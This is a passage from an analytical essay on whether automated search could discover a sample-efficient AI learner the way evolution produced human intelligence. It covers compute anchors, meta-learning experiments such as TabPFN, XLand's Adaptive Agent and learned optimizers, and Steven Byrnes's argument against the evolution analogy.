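This reply doesn't cover the earliest or the last steps. Humans and octopuses share everything that evolved before their lineages split, including neurons, so those steps could have been extremely unlikely. Some of them matter little to an AI developer, who doesn't need to evolve a living cell. Only one lineage developed language and engineering, so convergence can't show that the last steps were easy.

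The timing of that last stretch helps a little. Shulman and Bostrom draw on a model by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, in which evolution must pass n hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen within the habitable time T, the average wait for each step is

T / (n + 1)

and, surprisingly, this doesn't depend on how hard the step is. With five hard steps in five billion years, the average wait is more than 800 million years. Apes appeared only about 20 million years before humans. If the move from ape to human had been one of the hard steps, a wait that short would occur only about 2% of the time. So the last stretch probably wasn't hard in this sense, though the model is a very simple one.

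Evidence from convergent evolution and from timing makes it less likely that the path from simple animals to clever ones needs a correction of many orders of magnitude. That evidence can't rule out a large correction for whatever made simple nervous systems so easy to improve, which a developer would also have to reproduce.

### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) started with a fixed amount of compute and asked what people could do with it. In this thought experiment, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, and researchers have five years to use them. Their largest projects use 10³⁵ FLOP, compared with about 10²³ for the largest real projects of 2020. Kokotajlo sketched five things they might build and asked how likely it was that at least one would be transformative.

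One of the five, "Crystal Nights", comes closest to step 2 of the argument. Named after a short story by Greg Egan, it would evolve minds in a simplified artificial world. Its 10³⁵ FLOP is too little to repeat all of evolution, which Cotra estimates would take 10⁴¹, so the project has to take shortcuts. It would begin with small brains and move on to larger ones, using only a small part of its compute on the small ones, whereas most of the compute in Cotra's estimate is for worms.

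If a human-sized brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10³⁵ FLOP is enough to run one for about three trillion years. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any given time since then, their lives add up to 0.6 trillion years. By this rough calculation, 10³⁵ FLOP could repeat the human branch of evolution about five times, if simulating the environment took no compute and the process could start from something like an ape. Kokotajlo thought that a brain-sized version of the AI systems that already play computer games might provide such a start.

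Kokotajlo first put the chance that one of the five projects would work at 90%, then lowered it to 80%. One reviewer complained that the scenarios describe enormous inputs and leave readers to assume the results will be impressive. A sceptic raised a more specific objection to another of the five projects, which would copy a scanned brain roughly and use an evolutionary search to fill in the missing details. The sceptic calculated that doing this for a nematode, by simulating 302 neurons for a day with 100 candidates in each of 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost around three dollars at the time. Yet as far as the sceptic knew, nobody had made a convincing digital worm.

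Kokotajlo answered that worms may be unusually hard to copy for their size, since the genes can specify each of the 302 neurons individually, and that a useful AI needn't copy any animal faithfully. Both points are fair, but the worm still illustrates how a search can have enough computing power and fail because somebody set it up wrongly.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay against the evolution analogy gave a much lower figure. The commenter accepted that progress had been disappointing in meta-learning, in which training across many tasks produces a system that learns new ones quickly, and therefore expected a fully automatic search for a learner to need something like 10³³ operations with foreseeable algorithms, instead of 10²⁸. The comment gives no derivation, so the number is only an informed guess. It can be so far below the computing needed to repeat evolution because it assumes a search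 that uses gradient descent wherever possible.

### Compared with the computers of 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model for which it has an estimate. Developers don't always publish these figures, so newer models may have used more. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which is equivalent to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The last column of the table shows how long the whole site would need at that speed.

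| Search | FLOP | Multiple of the Grok 4 run | Time at New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 8 days |
| Automatic search, commenter's lower figure | 10²⁸ | 20 | 5 months |
| Automatic search, commenter's higher figure | 10³³ | 2 million | 45,000 years |
| Kokotajlo's thought experiment | 10³⁵ | 200 million | 4.5 million years |
| Evolution anchor with Cotra's largest savings | 10³⁶ | 2 billion | 45 million years |
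| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion | 4.5 trillion years |

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach 10³³ FLOP in about nine years and 10⁴¹ in about twenty, but growth can't stay that fast for so long because much of it has come from spending more money. At 2020 prices, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, the evolution anchor would cost 10²⁴ dollars, roughly ten billion times the world's yearly output. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would eventually fall by a factor of a million. Together with the largest savings from better methods, that would reduce the cost to about ten trillion dollars, which is still more than any company or government could easily spend on one project.

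A literal repeat of evolution will therefore be infeasible for decades, and perhaps permanently if the corrections for luck or for the environment are large. But a search at 10³³ FLOP would be possible after another decade of growth at the recent rate, or perhaps sooner with a few good ideas about how to search.

### Whether evolution's cost predicts anyone else's

In an essay replying to Cotra, Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that evolution and human researchers take different paths to intelligence, so the compute evolution used doesn't indicate how much researchers will need. Researchers can have an insight and rebuild a system around it, which natural selection can't do. A new idea can also change the kind of algorithm, and then the compute the old algorithm needed doesn't help predict what the new one will need. For example, finding a name in a telephone directory of a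 million names may take a million steps if you read from the beginning, but it takes about twenty if you open the directory in the middle and discard the wrong half each time.

Defenders of the anchor reply that the compute used by one process can be a sensible ceiling for another, even if the two are very different. If blind selection produced intelligence with a certain amount of compute, people who can also think probably won't need more. They add that the two paths aren't independent, because researchers have borrowed some of their ideas from brains. This seems to justify treating the anchor as a ceiling, except that the selection effect could mean blind selection usually fails with that amount. But a ceiling many trillions of times above current practice doesn't help much in predicting a date, and on this point Yudkowsky's argument is stronger.

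Two retrospectives from 2026 disagree about how well the report as a whole has held up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises Cotra for foreseeing that growth in computing would drive progress. It blames the late forecast mainly on her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real gain was about 200%. Combined with the growth in computing, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra's assumptions implied. Putting the measured rates into a later version of the model moves its estimate for human-level AI to 2030. On this account, the strange anchors at the two extremes roughly cancelled out.

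*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that if a method produces one absurd estimate, people should trust its other estimates less, even when the errors cancel out and the average looks sensible. It also disagrees with Astral Codex Ten about whether models that reason at length before answering, which appeared in 2024, are the kind of new idea that Yudkowsky had said would upset the calculation. The critique holds that they are, while Astral Codex Ten considers them too small a change.

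Neither retrospective tests the evolution anchor, because nobody has tried to rerun evolution. Language models became useful with less than a hundred-trillionth of the compute that the anchor estimates. This fits Yudkowsky's view that researchers would find another path, though the one they found depended on human text.

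## Learning methods that search has already found

Researchers in meta-learning have run many searches for an inner learner, all of them far smaller than evolution. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) explains the method with photographs of animals. A network trained in the ordinary way to tell cats from dogs may not be able to tell cats from horses. In meta-learning, the network works through many small problems, each with different animals and only a few pictures of each. The outer search improves the skills that the problems share, such as finding the animal in the picture or comparing the shapes of ears. The final test uses animals that never appeared in training, again with only a few pictures of each.

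Meta-learning experiments test step 3, the claim that a search can produce a learner that learns faster than the search does. They also show how much new tasks can differ from the training tasks before the learner stops being fast.

### A network that learns about coins

Suppose a researcher has a million bent coins. Each has a fixed probability p of landing heads, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The researcher tosses each coin 20 times and uses SGD to train a network to predict every toss from that coin's earlier tosses. The network outputs a probability, and the lower the probability it gave to the actual result, the larger its error.

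A coin lands heads three times in a row with probability p³, which averages 1/4 over all the coins, so about 250,000 coins start with three heads. It lands heads four times in a row with probability p⁴, which averages 1/5, or 200,000 coins. So of the 250,000 coins that start with three heads, 200,000 land heads again. The network's average error is lowest if it answers 4/5, and SGD pushes it towards that answer. For h heads in n tosses, the same reasoning gives

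(h + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession, and no programmer put it into the network. After training, if the researcher shows the network three heads in a row from a new coin, it predicts heads with a probability close to 4/5, without any change to its parameters. The outer search used 20 million tosses and the inner learner used three.

SGD can also learn about the new coin directly. Take a model with one parameter, the log-odds of heads, that starts at a 50% prediction, and let SGD adjust it after every toss with a step size of 0.1. After three heads, it predicts heads with a probability of only 0.54. A larger step would raise the prediction faster, but the prediction would then keep swinging with every later toss. Laplace's rule makes large changes at first and smaller ones as the tosses add up. In this small case, SGD has found a learner that is more sample-efficient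 than SGD. Finding it takes 20 million tosses, which is not worthwhile to save a few tosses on a single coin. It is worthwhile if there are many coins to learn about, or if a computer can easily simulate the training tosses.

The saving comes from what the network has learned about coins in general. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal connection between this kind of training and Bayesian inference, in which the training tasks supply the prior, or what the learner expects before seeing any data. If the prior is wrong, the learner does worse. Suppose the new coins are all fair. After three heads, the network still predicts heads with probability 0.8, when the right answer is 0.5. More data fixes this, and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses Laplace's rule gives exactly 0.5.

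Some mistakes never go away. If the researcher had trained the network only on coins with p between 0.4 and 0.6, its best answer after three heads would be 0.52, which is much better for ordinary coins. But given a trick coin that lands heads 95% of the time, the best predictor for those training coins would never go above 0.6, even after a million tosses. And if a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule keeps predicting about 50%, because it only counts. A person would notice the pattern within ten tosses or so. (All this assumes that the network follows the rule perfectly. A real network may do something stranger on data unlike its training data, such as a sequence of 500 tosses when it has only ever seen 20.)

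### Learning from tables

Laplace's rule fits on one line, so people can find it without a search. TabPFN applies the same idea to tables, where the best rule is unknown. A table might have a row for each patient, columns for age and blood pressure, and a last column that records whether the patient recovered. The task is to fill in the last column for new patients. For about twenty years, the best methods were mostly gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small flowcharts and must be trained separately on each table.

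Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained TabPFN entirely on made-up tables. For each table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, feeds in random noise, and passes it along the arrows through randomly chosen functions, such as a sine, a threshold rule or a small neural network. Some points in the diagram become columns, and one becomes the column to predict. The network receives the whole table with some answers missing, and SGD trains it to fill them in. Training used about 100 million tables and took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. Given a real table, TabPFN uses the rows with known answers to predict the missing ones in one pass, without changing its parameters.

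The tests covered 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows each. TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and beat every other method, even those tuned for four hours. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, it averaged 0.939 on classification without tuning, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree method. With both tuned, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. When Hollmann and colleagues removed half the rows, TabPFN still did as well as the next best method did with all of them.

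This is good evidence for step 3 because the comparison included ordinary neural networks trained on each table separately. On small tables, the learner that gradient descent found needs less data than a network trained by gradient descent on that table alone. But the saving is only about twofold, which is tiny compared with the gap in data between a person and evolution.

Later versions handle a much wider range of tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs, describes a model that takes up to a million rows, compared with 1,000 for the first version. It ranks first of 89 on TabArena, a public benchmark for tables, where it beats the best method of the older kind 96% of the time. The results are more mixed on BeyondArena, a benchmark in which the rows to predict may come from a later period than the known rows, or from a hospital or country absent from them. TabPFN-3.5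 is first overall there too, but carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still do best on large tables and on those with a shift in time or place. On shifted tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 does as well as these networks.

The coin example suggests why its advantage would shrink on large tables. The prior matters a lot after three tosses, but after a million, any sensible method gives nearly the same answer. A specialised method that spends hours fitting one big table can then do better.

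Other groups have found TabPFN useful on data its developers never saw. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies it to explosives and similar substances without further training, in a fraction of the time it takes to tune and fit a tree method. It doesn't outperform older methods on every task, as the title of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* indicates.

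TabPFN also bears on step 5, since the original version learned from no real data, let alone data about people. However, people chose its random functions so that the made-up tables would resemble the real ones they expected it to meet. Prior Labs adjusted the table generator for version 3.5 to cover kinds of data on which earlier versions had struggled. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax* that making such networks deeper now brings little, and that most of the remaining gains lie in better made-up tables and in how the network reads the columns and rows. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training an earlier version on real tables and got better results on 29 small datasets. So a random generator replaced human data, but it works partly because people knew what real tables look like.

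### Learning new tasks in a simulated world

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tests a learner that has to explore, unlike one that fills in a table from rows somebody else has collected. The learner is the Adaptive Agent, which DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world called XLand. Each task has its own laws. In one, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together and leave a purple cube in their place. The agent gets a goal and sees the world through a camera, but some of the laws may be hidden, so it has to try combinations, some of which use up an object it needs. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets and the agent tries again with its memory intact.

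The outer search was RL, with a pool of 25 billion tasks and 100 billion steps. At 7.5 steps per second of simulated time, that is about 420 years of play. When training ended, the researchers froze the parameters and gave the agent new tasks, with up to 13 trials on each, or less than nine minutes of play per task. The outer search therefore had about 25 million times as much experience as the inner learner gets on a new task. With more trials, the agent's score rose on over 80% of the test tasks.

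The researchers also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both the agent and human players. Both improved from trial to trial, and on most tasks the agent improved at least as quickly as the people. The people complained of lag, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores. Videos show the agent testing combinations of objects until it finds one that works, then repeating it more efficiently.

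Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the argument as a whole. A crude search that used no human demonstrations, text or ratings produced an agent that explores, works out hidden laws and uses them within minutes. The people in the comparison had the advantage of a lifetime of handling objects, but the agent had centuries of practice in XLand itself. The result therefore shows that the agent learns new XLand tasks about as fast as people do, but it doesn't show whether the agent would learn other things as fast.

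The agent's failures are what one would expect from the coins. People solved a task called Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another, but the agent couldn't, because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Agents trained on the full 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the gain was greater for the larger network. This suggests that a developer can widen the range of tasks an agent can handle by making the training world more varied, though somebody has to design that world.

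People also supplied much of the learning system. An older type of network, without the attention mechanism that lets a model look back at particular past moments, failed to adapt in these tasks. Picking training tasks at random gave much worse results than automatically picking tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

### Searching for the update rule

TabPFN and the Adaptive Agent keep what they learn in temporary memory. Other researchers have searched for new ways to change the parameters. A learned optimizer replaces SGD's fixed formula with a small neural network that takes the slopes and other statistics as input and outputs the parameter changes. An outer search trains this small network by using it to train many other networks and measuring how well they perform.

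In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) searched for an optimizer on a very large scale at Google. They used an evolution strategy, which scored each candidate optimizer by the final error of a complete training run. They preferred this to exact gradients because small changes in the optimizer can greatly change the outcome of a long training run.

The search took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). On 83 small test tasks, VeLO trained networks faster than Adam, the standard optimizer, even when Adam's step size was tuned, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of a more elaborate hand-designed optimizer. Faster training means less data only when every step uses new examples, so these figures measure sample efficiency less directly than the TabPFN results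 do.

VeLO did much worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. Hardly any of its training tasks had used models with even about 25 million. Its advantage also disappeared in runs of more than about 200,000 steps. In one RL test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still instead of walking. And as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, VeLO must be told at the start how many steps the training will take.

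In 2026 a small university group developed an optimizer called Celo2 (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, *CELO2*). Their outer search took 4.5 GPU-hours, about 650,000 times fewer chip-hours than VeLO's, and used only four kinds of image recognition problem, with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. Celo2 still outperformed both VeLO and a tuned version of Adam at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in its own training. On a large image recognition task, it reached VeLO's final error in about half as many steps.

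The search itself was smaller than VeLO's, so the improvement must have come mostly from how people set it up. They no longer asked the search to find the step size, which a person now tunes for each task. They rescaled every update to a standard size, so that the learned part has to choose only a direction. They also randomly rescaled the networks in the training tasks, to make four tasks behave like many. To measure how much such choices matter, Moudgil and colleagues trained a small language model with a basic version of Celo2 and changed one thing at a time:

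| Version of the optimizer | Error of the language model (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Basic Celo2 | 3.812 |
| Without rescaling the updates | 3.961 |
| With 4 units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| Without randomly rescaled training tasks | 4.417 |

The full version adds two more human ideas, and another test shows that the learned part then contributes little. Muon, an optimizer designed by hand, takes a running average of recent slopes and applies a mathematical operation that evens out the update across directions. Celo2 borrows this operation. In one comparison, on a language model with 124 million parameters, the two optimizers differed only in that Muon applied the operation to the running average and Celo2 applied it to the output of the learned network. Muon's final error was 3.3564 and Celo2's was 3.3559. The default version of Celo2 did slightly worse than Muon, at 3.3679.

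Celo2 shows that a search using little compute can find part of a good learning method once people have built the rest. It does not prove that such a search can now find much better learning methods than people can. VeLO is stronger evidence of what a search can find with less human help, but only for tasks like those it was trained on.

A more impressive case comes from reinforcement learning. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a search at Google DeepMind for the rule by which an agent learns from reward. The rule was a neural network that started out random. Many agents, each in its own environment, changed their parameters according to the network's output, and an outer search adjusted the network so that the agents would do better. The outer search used gradients, and computing them through so much learning took considerable engineering. The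 agents also made some predictions to which the researchers had given no meaning, and the search found uses for them. Some turned out to track upcoming large rewards, and others tracked how random the agent's own choices were about to become.

A rule discovered on 57 Atari games worked unchanged on two families of unfamiliar games. Oh and colleagues then repeated the search with those families included, for a total of 103 environments, and tested both rules on a survival game, a dungeon game and a box-pushing puzzle that neither search had used. Across these tests the discovered rules beat the best existing algorithms or were competitive with them, and adding more varied environments to the search improved the rule. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had reported an earlier rule that also carried over from toy problems to Atari, but they described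 its performance there only as non-trivial.

The range is unusually wide, since learned RL rules often transfer badly. But an agent that uses the discovered rule still starts each new game from scratch, and the experiment compared it with other algorithms rather than with people. The experiment therefore shows that search can improve on the rules experts write, but not that it can find a learner with human sample efficiency.

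### In-context learning in language models

Language models are the largest example of an inner learner, and one that appeared without anyone designing the training tasks. Much pretraining text has patterns that hold only within one document, as in a list of words with their translations or a story with invented names. To predict the next word, the network has to pick up the pattern from the text so far. Each document is like a new coin in the coin example. Next-word prediction therefore rewards a network for learning quickly from context, even if the developers only wanted it to predict text.

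It is hard to tell how much of this is learning and how much is recognition. Impressive learning from a few examples is possible only if the learner already knows most of the answer. Given "cat, tac; dog, god; bird", a model will probably continue with "drib", but it has seen reversed words before, so it only has to work out which familiar rule applies. Picking one rule out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, which two or three examples can supply. If someone instead invented 1,000 words and assigned them at random to 1,000 familiar meanings, the full list would contain about 8,500 bits, and no learner could work it out from three examples.

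In small networks the two abilities can appear one after the other. During meta-training on artificial tasks, a network may first memorise the tasks, then learn to recognise which one it is facing, and only later become able to learn a new task. With a large language model, it is hard to tell which stage a given success represents, because nobody can easily check what was absent from its training text. The Adaptive Agent's developers could check, because a program had generated every training task. Hoppmann and Scholz similarly complain that without precise definitions and measures, researchers can't tell whether the new abilities of large models are genuine meta-learning.

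In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's language model o3-mini a hand-designed RL algorithm and asked it to write improved versions. It saw the scores of its earlier attempts before writing the next one, so it was learning from a few results in its context. Searches like this usually test tens of algorithms. The search by mutation and selection that produced the Lion optimizer tested 30,000 in a single run, although it also started from hand-designed methods. The problems were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a language model can get hundreds of times more out of each trial than blind variation does.

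To get that result, the language model needed a good existing algorithm as a starting point, and it had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about RL. So the result supports step 3, since SGD produced something that searches far more efficiently than random mutation, but it doesn't support step 5.

Researchers can measure in-context learning precisely on tables, and TabPFN-3.5 shows that this kind of learning can outperform conventional training on most tabular datasets. But TabPFN-3.5 is a specialised network, and a general language model seems to need extra training for the same job. *Real-TabPFN* cites a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned to make predictions from a few rows after its developers trained it further on real tables.

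None of these in-context learners changes its parameters, so whatever a model works out during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Developers can have the model write notes and reread them later, but this preserves facts much better than skills. Keeping everything in the context soon takes a lot of computation. For tables with more than 128,000 rows, the computing time of TabPFN-3.5 grows with the square of the number of rows, so ten times as many rows take a hundred times as long. The Adaptive Agent's effective memory was 1,800 steps, or four minutes, and it started afresh with every new task.

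People, by contrast, keep adding to what they know for decades. To make a model's learning last, developers currently have to change its parameters, usually with SGD or a close relative, which needs much more data than in-context learning does. A better update rule might solve this, but the one that Oh and colleagues found has been tested on games, not on language models that learn from daily use. Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning is the kind of learning that the argument requires. Experiments so far support step 3 for learning that takes minutes, on tasks that resemble the training tasks, but none has produced a learner that keeps building on its own experience for years.

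## Whether search or human engineers will design the learner

People built much of every learner in these experiments, including the network, the training tasks and usually most of the learning algorithm. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that people will also write the AGI's learning algorithm themselves, and that automatic search will at most tune some of its settings. If he is right, developers will never take the route in step 2, but steps 3 to 5 could still come true of a learner that people designed.

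### Three conditions and a different analogy

Byrnes uses "evolution analogy" only for a way of developing AGI that meets three conditions:

- An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, automatically searches for an inner algorithm.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so people may look at the result and have no idea how it learns.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, so it can answer a question while the outer algorithm is switched off.

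Evolution and the human brain meet all three. Byrnes thinks AGI could easily meet two of the conditions. Developers might run an automatic search over the number of layers or the step size, but within a program that people designed and understand. Or the AGI might be a system that never stops training, which is how Byrnes sees human learning. He doubts that all three will hold together, and proposes a different comparison:

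| In biology | Evolution analogy | Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Engineers writing code, perhaps with a search over a few settings |
| Genome | The parameters that training adjusts | The code for training and running the model |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the trained model learns while running | Training |

The analogy we choose affects how worrying a language model's need for data looks. Under the evolution analogy, the trillions of words in pretraining correspond to the experience of all our ancestors, so we would expect the amount to be huge. Under Byrnes's analogy, they correspond to one childhood, which makes the model a very slow learner, and the remedy is for somebody to write a better learning algorithm.

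### Which algorithms suit automatic design

Byrnes noted that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but didn't breed thousands of generations of flying machines, and that people invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm. A commenter objected that AI differs from aviation because it already relies on massive automatic search, and that trained models have improved enormously with little change to the outer algorithms that train them. Byrnes conceded that such comparisons have limits, but replied that people had improved the outer algorithms too, for example by inventing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

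His stronger argument is that automatic design works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image recogniser fits both conditions, since a computer can run it a thousand times a second, or 86 million times a day, and it needs to capture what trucks look like from every angle. Learning algorithms fit less well, because developers often run one for weeks on a supercomputer, and it may rest on a few simple principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

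A lifelong learner would take even longer to test. People take years to build a common-sense picture of the world, and early versions of an AGI would barely work, so Byrnes expects each trial to last weeks or months at least. Suppose a trial takes one month, a company runs 30 candidates side by side, and the search records only which one did best. That gives 4.9 bits a month, or fewer than 600 bits in ten years, about as much information as one line of computer code. Byrnes thinks engineers would look at each result, form a theory about what went wrong and run small tests rather than wait for the search.

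This arithmetic assumes that each trial is full-length and yields only a ranking. Neither assumption held for Google DeepMind's search for a reinforcement learning rule, because its agents learned simple games in short trials and the search used gradients. But nobody knows whether a rule found in short trials would support years of learning, so Byrnes's argument is still plausible for that case.

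A search could also save time by passing knowledge from one candidate to the next, so that each one doesn't have to start from nothing. Byrnes replies that people would first have to design a separate store for the knowledge, and that this design would determine much of how the AGI works. Daniel Kokotajlo objects that an evolutionary search could simply copy chunks of a trained brain into its offspring. Byrnes answers that it is hard to know which parts of an opaque network are knowledge and which are the learning algorithm. A search that confused the two would edit facts when it was supposed to improve the learner.

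### The 104 bits

One commenter complained that the essay ignored work on evolving learning algorithms, including Clune's proposal and learned optimizers. The commenter's best example was a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference (TD) learning. In this classic method, a program corrects its forecast of future reward using a forecast it makes slightly later.

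Byrnes noted that to run the best algorithm from that project, he would first have to write probably thousands of lines of ordinary code to choose actions, store past experience and carry out gradient descent. The search supplied only the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. He calculated that it contained at most 104 bits, which is enough to pick one formula out of 2 × 10³¹ but only as much as 13 characters of text take up on a computer. The researchers had deliberately made their search language able to express existing algorithms, including TD learning, so Byrnes wasn't surprised that the search found TD learning.

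The count is a fair measure of how much of the design came from the search, but it says little about how valuable that contribution was, since a human researcher's best idea can also fit on one line. The DeepMind rule is also harder to reconcile with Byrnes's argument, because the researchers had to study it afterwards to learn what some of its predictions meant. In 2021 Byrnes knew of no project of this kind with state-of-the-art results. Now there is one, at least for games, although people still built the agents that use the rule.

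Byrnes wrote that AGI might be only a few more outer searches away, though he doubted it, and he did not claim that such searches are useless. He rejected the idea that a search might produce an AGI based on, say, reinforcement learning and planning without anyone noticing that it contained either. Designing so many hidden algorithms would take far more bits than he thought a slow outer search could supply.

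### Whether a model that already knows a lot will also learn

Byrnes thought the evolution analogy was most plausible if SGD produced a model that already understands the world when it is switched on and can then extend that understanding indefinitely by itself. But he argued that the more such a model knew at the start, the less training would reward it for learning. For example, a model rewarded for reading a biology textbook and answering a quiz can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology.

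Evolution couldn't take the second option. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has over 100 trillion synapses. Nearly all of a person's knowledge therefore has to come after birth. (Byrnes later acknowledged that nobody can convert synapses neatly into stored information, but he thinks the conclusion survives even very cautious assumptions.)

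Making the training material unpredictable, as in the previous section's experiments, partly solves this problem. However much DeepMind's Adaptive Agent has already learned, it cannot predict in advance which hidden law applies in a new task, and a language model cannot predict in advance the names in a story that somebody has just made up. Training on such material therefore rewards learning as well as knowledge. But usually only a little changes from one task to the next. To reward a model in this way for learning a whole unfamiliar science, developers would need many such sciences.

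Byrnes also objected that developers would have to solve the hardest problem twice, once for learning during training and again for learning afterward. For example, a model might encounter during training the claim that demand falls when prices rise, along with studies finding that minimum wages don't cause unemployment. SGD can change the parameters until the model has a view that accounts for both. If the model encounters the same puzzle after training, it must reach that view by some other mechanism and store the result outside its parameters. Byrnes expected developers to find it simpler to keep running SGD, the outer algorithm.

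Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, already did some of this through in-context learning. Byrnes found this impressive but compared it to people combining ideas they already have. Someone who has never seen a hat made of bananas knows at once roughly what it weighs and how to pick it up. Learning linear algebra is different because each concept builds on the last, and Byrnes thinks nobody can do it without lasting changes in the brain.

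Shah was not convinced that AGI has to build such tall towers of ideas, since most people don't, especially without paper. An AI could also keep what it learns in an external memory. Byrnes answered with the example of a bicycle mechanic, who gradually learns thousands of connected facts about how a loose chain looks, how it feels to the rider and what fixes it. The brain stores these so that the right one comes up at the right moment. Notes don't come up this way, and the right one gets harder to find and use as they accumulate.

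Shah and Byrnes agreed on the crux, which Shah described as whether a reasonably efficient AGI could work without changing its own parameters after training. Shah thought it could, and expected developers to keep retraining their systems, with days or more of use between rounds. A reviewer of Byrnes's draft expected the inner learner to change its own parameters, using an update rule that training had discovered. The reviewer said it would support Byrnes's view if ordinary SGD with a smaller step size turned out to work instead.

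### The cost of running a learner that nobody designed

Even if a search found a good learning algorithm, Byrnes expects it to run slowly. When programmers write one program to sort a list and another to split a sound into frequencies, a compiler translates each into instructions that suit the chip. But two neural networks of the same design run almost identical instructions, mostly multiplications of tables of numbers, whatever they have learned. If the learner needs to store and look up records, the search has to build a memory out of those multiplications, even though the chip already has one. Byrnes thinks the slowdown could reach many orders of magnitude.

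A commenter thought it would be well under tenfold for practically any algorithm people care about, because developers can choose a network whose basic operations suit the hardware, and the search will find good ways to use them. Byrnes replied with the example of tree search, in which a program explores possible sequences of moves and keeps track of where it has been. An LSTM, an older type of network, could do this only by laboriously imitating a general-purpose computer. He agreed that nobody would use an LSTM for AGI, but said that people would design the better networks, as he had been arguing.

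Neither of them measured the penalty. Language models now avoid part of it by writing and running ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting a list. That helps with individual calculations, but in-context learning still happens inside the network, with whatever efficiency SGD produced.

If people write the algorithm, it might be very cheap to train. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes assumed for the sake of argument that the brain runs a learning algorithm unlike today's networks, and that researchers will eventually understand it. The 10²⁴ FLOP that one brain performs while growing up would have cost around $10 million in 2019. Byrnes expected well-written code to need less computation, because simulating neurons is a roundabout way to compute. For instance, one line of code for a sine wave might replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

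Under those assumptions, he thought there was a more than 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million. The data centre at New Carlisle could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about 24 minutes at full speed, if the work could be spread over all its chips. But these figures don't measure how hard the algorithm is to discover. They also give little support to step 5, since Byrnes expected developers to train the system largely on books and YouTube videos, along with virtual environments.

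### Whether AI would repeat humanity's sudden jump

Many people who use the evolution analogy expect the inner learner to suddenly pull far ahead of the search that made it, as human technology pulled ahead of natural selection. AI safety writers call this a "sharp left turn". Pope thinks it happened to humans because of a peculiar flaw in evolution. Every animal learns throughout its life, but selection can pass on only genes, so almost everything the animal learned is lost when it dies.

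Pope estimates how much learning was wasted by supposing that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates per evolutionary step if a generation lasts 20 years. Once humans could teach their children, some of this learning survived. If only one part in 10,000 survived, and a brain update is worth at least as much as an evolutionary step, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

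AI developers could not make a comparable gain by retaining learning that is now discarded, because they already put most of their compute into one large model that keeps what it learns. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubts that all the tuning runs together used as much compute as the final training run. He also cites a meta-learning method that spent 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner loop than on the outer. Other researchers later removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

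The history may be more complicated. Many animals pass information to their young without genes, by teaching, by chemical signals, or by changing their surroundings, as beavers do with dams. If passing on information without genes could give any species a 100,000-fold gain, it is odd that only one lineage got it.

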